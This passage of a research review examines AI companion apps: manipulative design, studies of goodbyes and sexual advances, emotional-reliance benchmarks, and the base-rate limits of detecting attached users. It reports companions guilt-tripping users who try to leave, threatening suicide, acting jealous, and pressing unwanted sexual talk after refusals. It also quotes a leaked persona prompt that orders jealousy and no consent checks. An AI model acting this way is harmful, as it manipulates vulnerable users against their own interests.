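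None of these trials, except perhaps *Love, Actually?*, measured whether anyone fell in love, and none appears to have tested for delusion. Researchers could hardly justify assigning a lonely or psychotic person to a chatbot designed to make them fall in love. It would be more acceptable to recruit people who already have an AI partner and randomly offer some of them a version that professes less love, as long as the change itself doesn't distress them.

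## How companion apps and personas are designed

Most of the trials changed one feature of a chatbot, such as its warmth or its readiness to agree. A commercial companion combines warmth with a face, a voice, a memory, notifications and a price list, so it is hard to tell which of these features increase attachment.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*. A researcher followed a fixed script on each app, signing up, trying the free features and then paying for a subscription. Team members then checked recordings of these sessions for "dark patterns", interface features that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

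All five apps in the study had dark patterns and strongly human-like characters, but they otherwise differed a lot. Replika offers a single companion in a furnished room, with a diary that suggests it carries on living while the app is closed. Linky has slot-machine games and a large catalogue of characters, mostly sexualised women. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert whenever the user opens a chat. Nomi has no games, levels or shop. A harmful feature in one app may therefore not exist in the others. The study also checked whether users mentioned the same behaviours in Google Play reviews, but reviews can't show whether a feature makes people more attached.

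### Sixteen romances up close

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. They then asked each participant to look through their chat history for particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation, and share screenshots. Thirteen did, so the study has the companion's exact words for many incidents. The participants are probably the same 16 people as in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, in which case the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

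Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups. One, "manufacturing intimacy", covers escalating the relationship, siding with the user and claiming to be real. A woman who used Claude and Gemini noticed that her chatbot had ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

In another group, "fostering co-dependency", the companion appears to need the user and keeps the conversation going. A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He then asked what was worrying it.

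The last group, "violating relational boundaries", includes possessiveness, unwanted sexual talk and staged quarrels. A woman's companion on Character.AI told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, the companion threatened to kill itself.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Such designs are older than AI companions. Some websites, for example, word the button to decline an offer so that clicking it feels like letting someone down. In the study's clearest case, a woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

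The study can't show that companies planned all this. Five of the 16 participants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, which aren't sold for romance. Another user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The threat left the woman afraid to try another AI relationship, so it didn't serve the product. The definition therefore fits the quarrel that ended at a paywall better than it fits the suicide threat.

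The source of a behaviour makes little difference to the person experiencing it, but it affects how a company can fix it. A company can quickly rewrite an instruction that tells a persona to be jealous. It needs to retrain the model if the jealousy came from training data, or moderate characters if a user uploaded a jealous one.

### Manipulative farewells

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, and in long conversations more than half do. This gives an app a recognisable moment at which to hold on to them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps responded. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, 200 times per app. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human user was trying to leave.)

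Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none. Every conversation was new and short, so the companions weren't reacting to the loss of a long relationship. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and creators may have made some of them possessive on purpose.

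De Freitas and colleagues identified six tactics and tested five, omitting the rarest, in which the companion ignores the goodbye. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received either a friendly farewell or one of the five tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

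| Reply to the goodbye | What the companion does | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | Accepts the goodbye | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something it still wants to say | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 60 |
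| Premature exit | Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The abstract reports up to 14 times as much engagement, but the baseline was very low. People who got an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, compared with 3.6 for those who got the hint.

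Much of this engagement came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. One person responded to the companion's pleas by reassuring it and telling it to take care of itself. In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept talking, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

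The results for intention to leave suggest that the market alone may not solve the problem. Restraint, neglect and pressure made people want to quit the app, so companies have a commercial reason to drop those tactics. But hinting at something unsaid kept people longest and didn't make them any keener to quit, even though they recognised it as manipulative, so a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

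None of these experiments measured attachment, and participants had known the companion for at most 15 minutes. A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but this is weak evidence about a year-long romance. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established bond, so "I need you" might be far more effective at keeping a devoted user from leaving than it was with these participants. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

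### Sexual advances by Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for complaints of sexual harassment in Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints, and human readers confirmed 800.

That is 2.3% of the negative reviews. It doesn't measure the share of users who were harassed, because most users never write a review, those who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain, and GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints. In 177 reviews, the companion persisted with unwanted behaviour, often after the user had said no. Another 106 described unwanted photos or requests for them, and 85 described safety features that failed. One person had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent advances and received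 them anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

In 93 reviews, a romantic or sexual approach led to an offer of a paid subscription. One reviewer's companion invited them to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message because it "missed" them.

The timing suggests that changes to the product caused many of the complaints. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and peaked that December at 2.97% of the month's reviews, before the press covered them. They fell after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. However, the company also changed other things in those years, including the underlying language model, and users started some of the scenes that turned harmful. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) found that sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of the harmful behaviour it identified in Replika,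 and that it often arose from role play.

These reviews are good evidence of a harm, but not of attachment. Most of the reviewers were disgusted or disappointed, and the advances gave them a reason to leave.

### Written instructions for a jealous girlfriend

Outsiders can usually only guess whether a persona's behaviour was planned. An exception is Ani, an animated character that xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, an X user posted on launch day what they said were Ani's instructions. The following month, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several personas, including Ani's. The wording below comes from a copy on a blog, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, which xAI isn't known to have confirmed.

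Much of the text is ordinary character writing. Ani is 22, comes from a small town, grew up with a dog called Dominus and dislikes small talk. But the prompt also tells the model that it is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship, expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and should shout expletives when jealous. The prompt instructs the model to be sexually explicit, to take the initiative most of the time, and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable discussing a topic, because that "feels unnatural". These instructions direct the model to make sexual advances and discourage it from checking that they are welcome.

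Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* describes a user who encountered the behaviour specified in the prompt. Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told it that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. It swore at him and expressed jealousy. He tried to reason with it and eventually deleted his chat history. The jealousy probably came from the company's instruction rather than the model's training or the user's role play. xAI did not respond to Conger's questions about the chatbots and their safeguards.

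Grok's companions also use game mechanics. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, described these in its risk assessment *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). Users raised their relationship level with a companion by spending time with it and doing things it "likes", and keeping up a "streak" unlocked clothing for it. The testers, who used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, also saw companions act possessively and compare themselves with the user's real friends.

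### Nine design choices

Showing that a design exists is much easier than showing that it makes people more attached. In the table below, "experimental" means researchers randomly assigned people to different versions and found a difference. "Observational" means users' accounts or chats link the design to attachment. "Only plausible" means the design is documented and could have this effect, but there is little or no direct evidence that it does.

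| Design choice | How it could feed attachment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Professing love | The user feels chosen and responds in kind | Experimental, but not separated from flattery |
| Sentience claims | The user believes that someone is there to love them back | Experimental for the belief, observational for attachment |
| Jealousy and neediness | The user feels responsible for the persona and guilty about leaving it | Observational |
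| Resistance to goodbyes | Conversations last longer and leaving becomes unpleasant | Experimental for longer conversations, only plausible for attachment |
| Unprompted messages | The persona seems to miss the user, and interrupts time with other people | Only plausible |
| Sexual escalation | Sexual intimacy deepens the bond | Only plausible |
| Memory | The persona seems to know the user, and a new one would not | Observational, with little effect in a trial |
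| Voice and avatar | The persona seems to have a body and to be present | Observational, with conflicting results from a trial |
| Payment for intimacy | Money already spent becomes a reason to stay | Only plausible |

Among design features that may deepen attachment, professing love has the strongest evidence. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, relationship-seeking chatbots left people sadder at parting, but those chatbots were probably also more sycophantic, which may account for some of the effect. The trial also made people more inclined to see AI as conscious, but it didn't test whether that belief deepened their attachment.

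Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that a companion's claims about itself can affect users whether or not they believe them. One woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would do so right away, and she concluded that he "probably really did love me". Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place. He recommended a nearby restaurant and said he had eaten there with colleagues. She knew he had made it up and still felt less lonely.

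Jealousy and neediness may make some people more attached and drive others away. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that a companion that seems anxious about being abandoned, or in need of protection, could harm its user. In one case that supports this, an interviewee's companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. But such behavior repelled Carlos, the woman whose companion threatened suicide, and the strangers who wanted to quit an app that said it needed them. People who are already attached may put up with neediness that would drive a new user away, so a company that tested it only on new users could wrongly conclude that it does no harm.

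Unprompted messages from companion apps are well documented. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was visiting her boyfriend's city when she got phone notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else. Common Sense Media's testers received notifications inviting them to continue sexual scenes. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees suspected that such messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but also thought her companion might need them to feel alive. One person's remark is weak evidence of how the messages affect users. A company could easily get better evidence by switching off the notifications for a random half of its users.

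Sexual content attracts some people, including a man in the same study who chose Kindroid because it allowed explicit images. But people can want explicit images without being attached to the persona, and many Replika reviewers found unrequested advances repellent.

Findings on memory differ between groups of users. People in long romances with a companion said in interviews that they felt cared for when it brought up a small detail from weeks before. In the four-week trial, which involved only short chats, memory had no effect on how much people liked a chatbot.

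One man who tried to leave Kindroid went back because its characters moved their faces and mouths as they talked. In the trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, however, voice users were less dependent than text users who had chatted for the same amount of time. ChatGPT's voice mode had no face and no romantic persona, so that result may not apply to a character like Ani.

The way a companion app charges may shape its design more than users' feelings do. A company that charges per message or to unlock intimacy earns more when the persona withholds affection or starts arguments, while one that offers affection for free and charges only for extra features gains little from conflict. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often companions start arguments under different pricing schemes.

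### Warmth and pressure

Many users would object that they came for the warmth and continuity. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees sent his companion photos of the terrible staff meals at work, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He knew it was virtual and was "deeply, deeply moved". A woman called Vivian told Conger that she had been happier and had gone back to writing poetry since meeting Valentine, xAI's male persona. According to HBS AI Institute, De Freitas also accepts that reliable support from a companion can be good for people, and he associates dysfunctional attachment with companions that respond inconsistently. A persona that forgot its user every night, or turned cold to discourage love, could also do harm.

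This is a good argument for warmth but not for pressure. A warm companion is kind whether or not the user does what it asks. A companion that applies pressure makes refusing unpleasant by sulking, pleading, threatening or holding something back. The difference is clearest when the user says no, wants to leave or mentions other people. For example, "I missed you" is warm when someone opens the app after a week away, but it is pressure when the app sends it to their phone during a date and asks why they are with somebody else.

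Some cases are harder to classify. When an interviewee told her Replika companion that she would like to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her, then added that until she did, "you always have me". That might reassure a shy person enough to go out, or it might make staying in more comfortable. Follow-up questions are also ambiguous, because friends ask them out of interest, but few friends end every message with one.

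Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, told Conger that users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app". Being able to do so is an advantage over having a human partner who won't accept a refusal, but it is a weaker defence of apps that plead with users who try to leave or send them notifications afterwards.

Flourish, a friendly companion app, accepted every goodbye when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. It is not a romance app, though, and it sold no premium extras at the time, so its makers had less to gain from keeping people online. Replika, Character.AI and Chai also accepted most goodbyes, which suggests that a companion can be affectionate without pressing users to stay.

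Removing pressure would not prevent attachment, and customers could still fall in love and, in some cases, be badly affected by it. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial weren't designed to be jealous or make people feel guilty, and people were still sadder to part with them. But pressure is the easier part of the design to give up, since enjoyment wasn't why people in the farewell experiment stayed.

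Designers could also make it easier to leave a companion. Knox and colleagues point out that human relationships have natural endings, whereas a persona can last indefinitely. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped. They compare this with Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset children, but some well-cared-for ones grew up, found a partner and left home. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similar happy ending might make parting from an AI companion less distressing.

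## Testing models and detecting users at risk

A company that decides to remove pleading and jealousy from its persona still has to check that they are gone, and it may want to know which users are at risk. This requires measuring four things: how the model behaves, how a conversation develops, what state the user is in, and whether anyone else is in danger. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. A persona could plead with a user who finds it funny and closes the app, or behave impeccably towards a user who is certain that it has chosen him. A user can also be desperately attached without endangering anyone.

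### Grading single replies

The model's behaviour is the easiest to measure, because testers can send the same messages to any number of models without involving a user. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a standard test of this kind, the *INTIMA* benchmark. They found 698 posts containing the word "companion" on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, chose 53 detailed personal accounts from them, and ended up with 31 behaviours to test. These include naming the chatbot, confiding grief to it, preferring it to people and calling it a romantic partner. Three language models each wrote four messages for every behaviour, and the researchers dropped four poor ones, leaving 368.

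The benchmark grades replies as reinforcing companionship, keeping boundaries or neutral. A reply reinforces companionship if the chatbot flatters the user, claims human-like feelings, tries to prolong the conversation or presents itself as better than people. A reply keeps boundaries if the chatbot points the user towards other people, admits that it can't replace a professional or resists being treated as a person. In one test message, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma 3 replied that this meant "so much" to it. Anthropic's Claude said it was glad, then encouraged the user to look after their human relationships. OpenAI's o3-mini partly reinforced companionship and partly kept boundaries.

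All four models tested in 2025, including Microsoft's Phi-4, produced replies that reinforced companionship much more often than replies that kept boundaries. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A high score for reinforcing companionship doesn't measure harm. A friendly follow-up question can count towards it, and nobody checked how the replies affected users. A model could also keep perfect boundaries by being cold to someone in distress. Kaffee and colleagues say that users need emotional support as well as boundaries.

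A later benchmark rewards some behaviour that INTIMA treats as a warning sign. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) had models hold longer conversations as friends or romantic partners and rated them on 11 measures of quality, including how willing the other party is to keep talking. INTIMA counts trying to keep the user talking as reinforcing companionship. A developer who optimised for the newer benchmark alone could therefore make a companion more pleasant and harder to leave.

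### What single-reply tests miss

Testing replies one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them, as Ifländer and colleagues warn. It also cannot show whether a chatbot starts professing love unprompted after three months.

Such tests also leave out much of the product, including its memory, notifications and prices, and often its persona. A model that declines to play a user's girlfriend might behave very differently with instructions like those written for Ani.

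Single-reply tests are still useful for catching blatant problems, such as a chatbot that insists it is human, and they are easy to repeat after every update. Passing them is a minimum requirement, because a companion that passes may still encourage harmful attachment.

### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance and said it would run the test on future models before release. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, gives the first results. Another language model graded GPT-5's replies according to OpenAI's policies. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the version released that October passed 97.6%.

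The automated scores imply that failures fell by 95%, but this probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, so they don't contradict each other, but the clinicians' result is a reason not to take the automated one at face value. Across the mental health topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

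OpenAI now also tests longer conversations. A simulated user, designed to be difficult, responds to whatever the model says, and a grader checks every reply the model gives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports these results for emotional reliance:

| Model | Replies that complied with policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 98.8% |
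| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 96.5% |

These scores can't be compared with those from October 2025, because the test is different. They also haven't improved steadily. The failure rate rose from 1.1% for the June model to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the two models comparable on this test, though, and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors.

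Even with a pass rate of 96%, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one failure if failures occurred at random (1 − 0.961²⁰). Real conversations should go better, because OpenAI deliberately made the test hard and failures probably cluster in a few conversations. But someone who talks to a companion for hours every day gives it many chances to fail.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, including a ban on romantic role play. On a separate test of emotional reliance for this group, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%, compared with 93.7% for the June model. OpenAI doesn't consider the difference significant.

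Anthropic's published tests concentrate on other risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has mental health evaluations for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but no separate one for emotional reliance. A post by Anthropic on users' well-being focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. People fall in love with Claude too, and although tests of sycophancy cover part of the problem, they don't measure how Claude responds to a user who is becoming dependent on it.

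The weakness of simulated users is that they write what a language model predicts an attached person would write, but don't actually fall in love, lose sleep or neglect their children. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that is developing such simulations to test chatbots before release. The team is also searching court documents for early signs of trouble, but court cases alone can't show whether a sign is just as common in harmless romances.

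### Signs in real conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to find such signs in real chats. The researchers used earlier studies to draw up 14 signs that a user may rely too much on an AI companion. They listed 35 possible harms separately so that they could check whether the signs and harms occurred together. Adults donated their Character.AI or Replika histories, and after removing transcripts that were purely role play, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

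Three to five people coded each transcript, and they agreed fairly well (a median of 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same signs. The detector scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. They combine the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| What the user does | Transcripts | Messages | Best detector score |
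|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 | 0.70 |
| Shares their private life | 35 | 608 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 | 201 | 0.91 |
| Seeks comfort from it | 16 | 178 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge emotional matters | 13 | 87 | 0.93 |
| Describes being emotionally affected by it | 9 | 32 | 0.91 |
| Is upset when it doesn't play its role | 8 | 42 | 0.77 |
| Is distressed after a conflict with it | 6 | 24 | 0.78 |
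| Says that it alone meets their needs | 5 | 16 | 0.96 |
| Says they don't need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says they feel less alone | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 3 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Worries that it doesn't care about them | 2 | 27 | 0.96 |
| Returns to it compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one sign appeared in 63% of the transcripts, but that doesn't mean 63% of users were over-reliant. The two most common signs are ordinary uses of a companion. For example, someone who asked a character about its "life as a spy" counted as treating it as a genuine companion. Returning compulsively and no longer needing other people are much closer to harmful attachment. They were among the rarest signs, and the detectors missed every instance.

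The researchers found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). They defined harm broadly, to include anger at the chatbot, dependency and attachment. The last two overlap with the signs of over-reliance, so some of the association between signs and harms is true by definition.

The transcripts also show how hard it is to judge harm from a chat. One user felt guilty about not making enough time for her romantic companion, Alaric, and sometimes thought it didn't care whether she came back. She also said it had helped keep her alive. A detector could correctly flag her distress and still be unable to tell whether she would be better off without Alaric.

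The detectors met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 signs, but they would probably do worse in a live product. The researchers picked the best configuration for each sign using the same data they scored it on. They also showed the detectors up to five turns after the message in question, which a live product wouldn't have when deciding how to reply.

Each test set also had an artificially high share of positive examples, with one for every four negatives. Only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection said that the AI alone met the user's needs. Suppose a detector finds 95% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With one positive for every four negatives, about 96% of its flags would be right. In the full collection, it would find 15 of the 16 but also flag 127 other messages, so only about 11% of its flags would be right.

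The researchers recommend that companies respond to signs that recur and build up, rather than to a single message. That is sensible, but they tested detectors only on individual messages and did not test whether a pattern predicts later harm. Their data are also poorly suited to studying slow changes, because half of the user histories with usable dates covered a few hours or less.

### How many users are attached

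A company also needs to know the base rate of attachment among its users to work out how many flags would be wrong across its whole service. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. It warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed, and it has since replaced the models those people were using.

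The figure doesn't measure how many people are in love with ChatGPT. It may include people who are attached to the chatbot as a friend, and it leaves out any romance that OpenAI's software didn't detect. It also doesn't measure how many people are harmed, although OpenAI was looking for attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

Anthropic reports that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because it measures the share of conversations, not people. A year-long romance in one thread would count as one conversation, while someone who opens ten threads a day to fix spreadsheets would add thousands to the total over the same year.

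### A worked example of the base rate

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% is correct, and that a detector catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented, but they would be respectable for a medical test. Apply the detector to 1.2 billion weekly users, the total OpenAI gave in September 2026:

| | Attached users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
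| Flagged | 1.62 million | 11.98 million | 13.60 million |
| Not flagged | 0.18 million | 1,186.22 million | 1,186.40 million |
| Total | 1.80 million | 1,198.20 million | 1,200 million |

The share of flags that are right is 1.62 ÷ 13.60, or about 12%. The same calculation works for a service of any size:

(0.0015 × 0.90) ÷ (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users, but there are 666 ordinary users for every attached one, so most of its flags are wrong. Catching more of the attached users would hardly help, because even if the detector found 99% of them, only 13% of its flags would be right. Cutting the original detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 57%. The proportion of users who are attached matters just as much. On a companion app where 10% of users were attached, 91% of the original detector's flags would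 be right.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Its detector is presumably stricter than the one in the example, or OpenAI corrects its estimate for errors, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of users can't directly produce an estimate of 0.15%.

A company can correct its estimate of how many users are attached without knowing which flags are wrong. In the example, the detector flags 1.1335% of all users. Subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate gives the true figure: (0.011335 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. But small errors in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were really 1.1%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.04% of users were attached, about a quarter of the original estimate. Any published figure for such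 a rare condition should therefore include the detector's measured error rates.

### Warnings, human review and privacy

If a company told every flagged user that they seemed too attached to their chatbot, about seven in eight messages would go to the wrong person. A novelist working on a love story might laugh it off, but someone who had confided in a chatbot after a bereavement might feel watched or ashamed. At this level of accuracy, only mild responses make sense, such as suggesting a break or asking how the user is getting on with friends. Even these need testing on people who really are attached.

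Human review would reduce the errors but be very expensive. At five minutes each, checking 13.6 million users every week would take about 28,000 full-time reviewers. Many of the decisions would also be hard, as the chats with Alaric suggest.

The loss of privacy may be a bigger obstacle. To find 1.6 million attached users, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 12 million others, which could include sexual fantasies, medical problems and secrets about people who never agreed to share them. Users who knew about this might stop confiding in the chatbot, including those who had mentioned suicide nowhere else. Automated checks that keep the results inside the system are less intrusive, but the company would still infer something intimate about each user.

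Repeating the check can help or make things worse. If the 1% of false alarms fell on different people at random each week, about 41% of ordinary users would be flagged at least once in a year. If a company instead required flags in two separate weeks, and errors were independent, 92% of the users it identified would really be attached, though it would catch only 81% of the attached users. Errors are unlikely to be that independent, since the novelist will probably write love scenes in both weeks, but this is still a good argument for looking at patterns over time.

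Changing the model's behaviour for everyone avoids most of these problems. A company can stop its persona from pleading when users say goodbye without knowing which users are attached to it. The case for detecting individual users is stronger for harms that changing the persona wouldn't prevent, such as a delusion that continues however often the chatbot corrects it.

### Danger to other people

Danger to others is much rarer than attachment, so the base-rate problem is far worse. Suppose one user in 100,000 were planning to hurt someone, or 12,000 of 1.2 billion users. A detector with the same accuracy would find 10,800 of them and wrongly flag about 12 million other users. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be right, so calling the police over a flag would be indefensible.

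An explicit threat is different because it is evidence of what a particular person intends to do. A user who names his wife, asks where she is staying and says he has bought a knife needs urgent attention whether or not he loves a chatbot. Danger is harder to detect when no single message reveals it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on such conversations about self-harm and violence, with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports large improvements over earlier results. The safeguard could also help with attachment, which develops over many conversations, but the published test doesn't cover that.

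### How the measurements could fit together

The table below sketches one way to combine tests of models, signs in conversations, questionnaires and structured professional judgement. Nobody has validated it, so it should not be used to make decisions about real people.

| What to measure | Evidence | Who would see it | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Long simulated conversations with the actual persona, including goodbyes and mentions of friends | The developer | Changing the model for everyone |
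| The course of the conversation | Several different signs that recur over weeks, such as distress when away from the companion and failed attempts to stop | Software only | More careful replies and an optional check-in |
| The user's state | Voluntary answers about attachment, with separate questions on sleep, work, money, relationships and beliefs about the companion | The user, and a clinician if the user agrees | An offer of help |
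| Danger to others | Threats, an identifiable target, attempts to approach them, weapons and past violence | A trained assessor | Action to protect the target |

The main point of the scheme is to keep the rows separate. If a company combined them into a single risk score, a happily married woman who adored her AI companion could score higher than a man who felt little for his but was planning to attack his former girlfriend.

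The software would not act just because a man told his companion every night that nobody else understood him. But if, over the next six weeks, he also mentioned missing work twice, deleted the app and came back in a panic, it would make the companion's replies more careful and offer him a short, optional questionnaire. If his answers showed that he was losing sleep and money and couldn't stop using the app, it would suggest seeing a clinician, who could check for a delusion.

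If the man instead wrote that he would get back at his brother for trying to separate him from his AI companion, the message would go directly to a trained assessor. The assessor would consider whether he had a plan, had approached his brother or had been violent before, then form an overall view of the danger. The assessor would treat his attachment score as background information, because no study has established how much this kind of attachment adds to the risk of violence.

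### A study that could validate it

To validate the scheme, researchers would have to recruit users before anyone knew how they would fare. A purely random sample would include too few cases. At OpenAI's rate, 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about 15 with heightened attachment, and perhaps one or two who came to serious harm. Researchers would need to recruit extra users whom the detector had flagged and a random sample of those it hadn't, then weight the results to match the whole population. Without the unflagged group, they couldn't tell how many cases the detector missed.

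Participants would agree to share their chats, fill in questionnaires every few months and have a clinical interview at the start and end of a year. With the participant's consent, partners or relatives could report separately on neglect and conflict. The people judging outcomes shouldn't know who had been flagged. Researchers would have to define harm in advance, or they could count any strong feeling about a chatbot as a bad result.

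The scheme would have to predict harm better than simpler information, such as hours of use and previous mental health problems. If it did, the researchers should test it again with the same thresholds on users of a different app, because signs that predict harm in Replika users might not predict it in ChatGPT users. They would then need a randomised trial to establish whether acting on the flags helps, because even an accurate warning could leave people worse off if it made them hide their relationship from everyone.

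Even a study this large couldn't validate the part about violence, because if one user in 100,000 were dangerous, following a million people would produce only about ten cases. Researchers would have to start with users known to have made threats or carried out attacks, and compare their chats with those of similar users who harmed nobody. That could show which signs are more common before violence, but not how likely a user who shows them is to become violent.

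## What happens when companions are restricted, changed or withdrawn

When a company changes its companion for everyone, the change affects attached users without the company having to identify them, and some experience it as a bereavement. Such changes also give researchers a natural experiment. Users aren't randomly assigned to groups, but they don't choose the date of the change, so a sudden shift in what they write straight afterwards is probably due to the change. Unlike most trials, these events involve people who already had an AI partner.

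*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 cases of companions being restricted, changed or withdrawn on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Half had safety, legal or similar compliance reasons, so attempts to protect users are a common cause of these losses. The company gave adequate warning in only ten cases and offered practical help, such as a way to export old chats, in only eight.

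### Replika's removal of erotic role play

In February 2023 Replika's companions began refusing erotic role play, though users could still talk to them. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the company also removed the feature for adults in other countries, without announcing it beforehand. According to Pang and colleagues, moderators of the Replika forum pinned suicide hotlines, and the backlash helped persuade the company to restore the feature for existing users. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Italy fined Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025 and that the app remains banned there.

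The restriction probably helped other users, since complaints of unwanted sexual advances in Replika's app reviews fell after it. A setting that let each adult reliably turn off sexual content might have protected those users without removing it for everyone else.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

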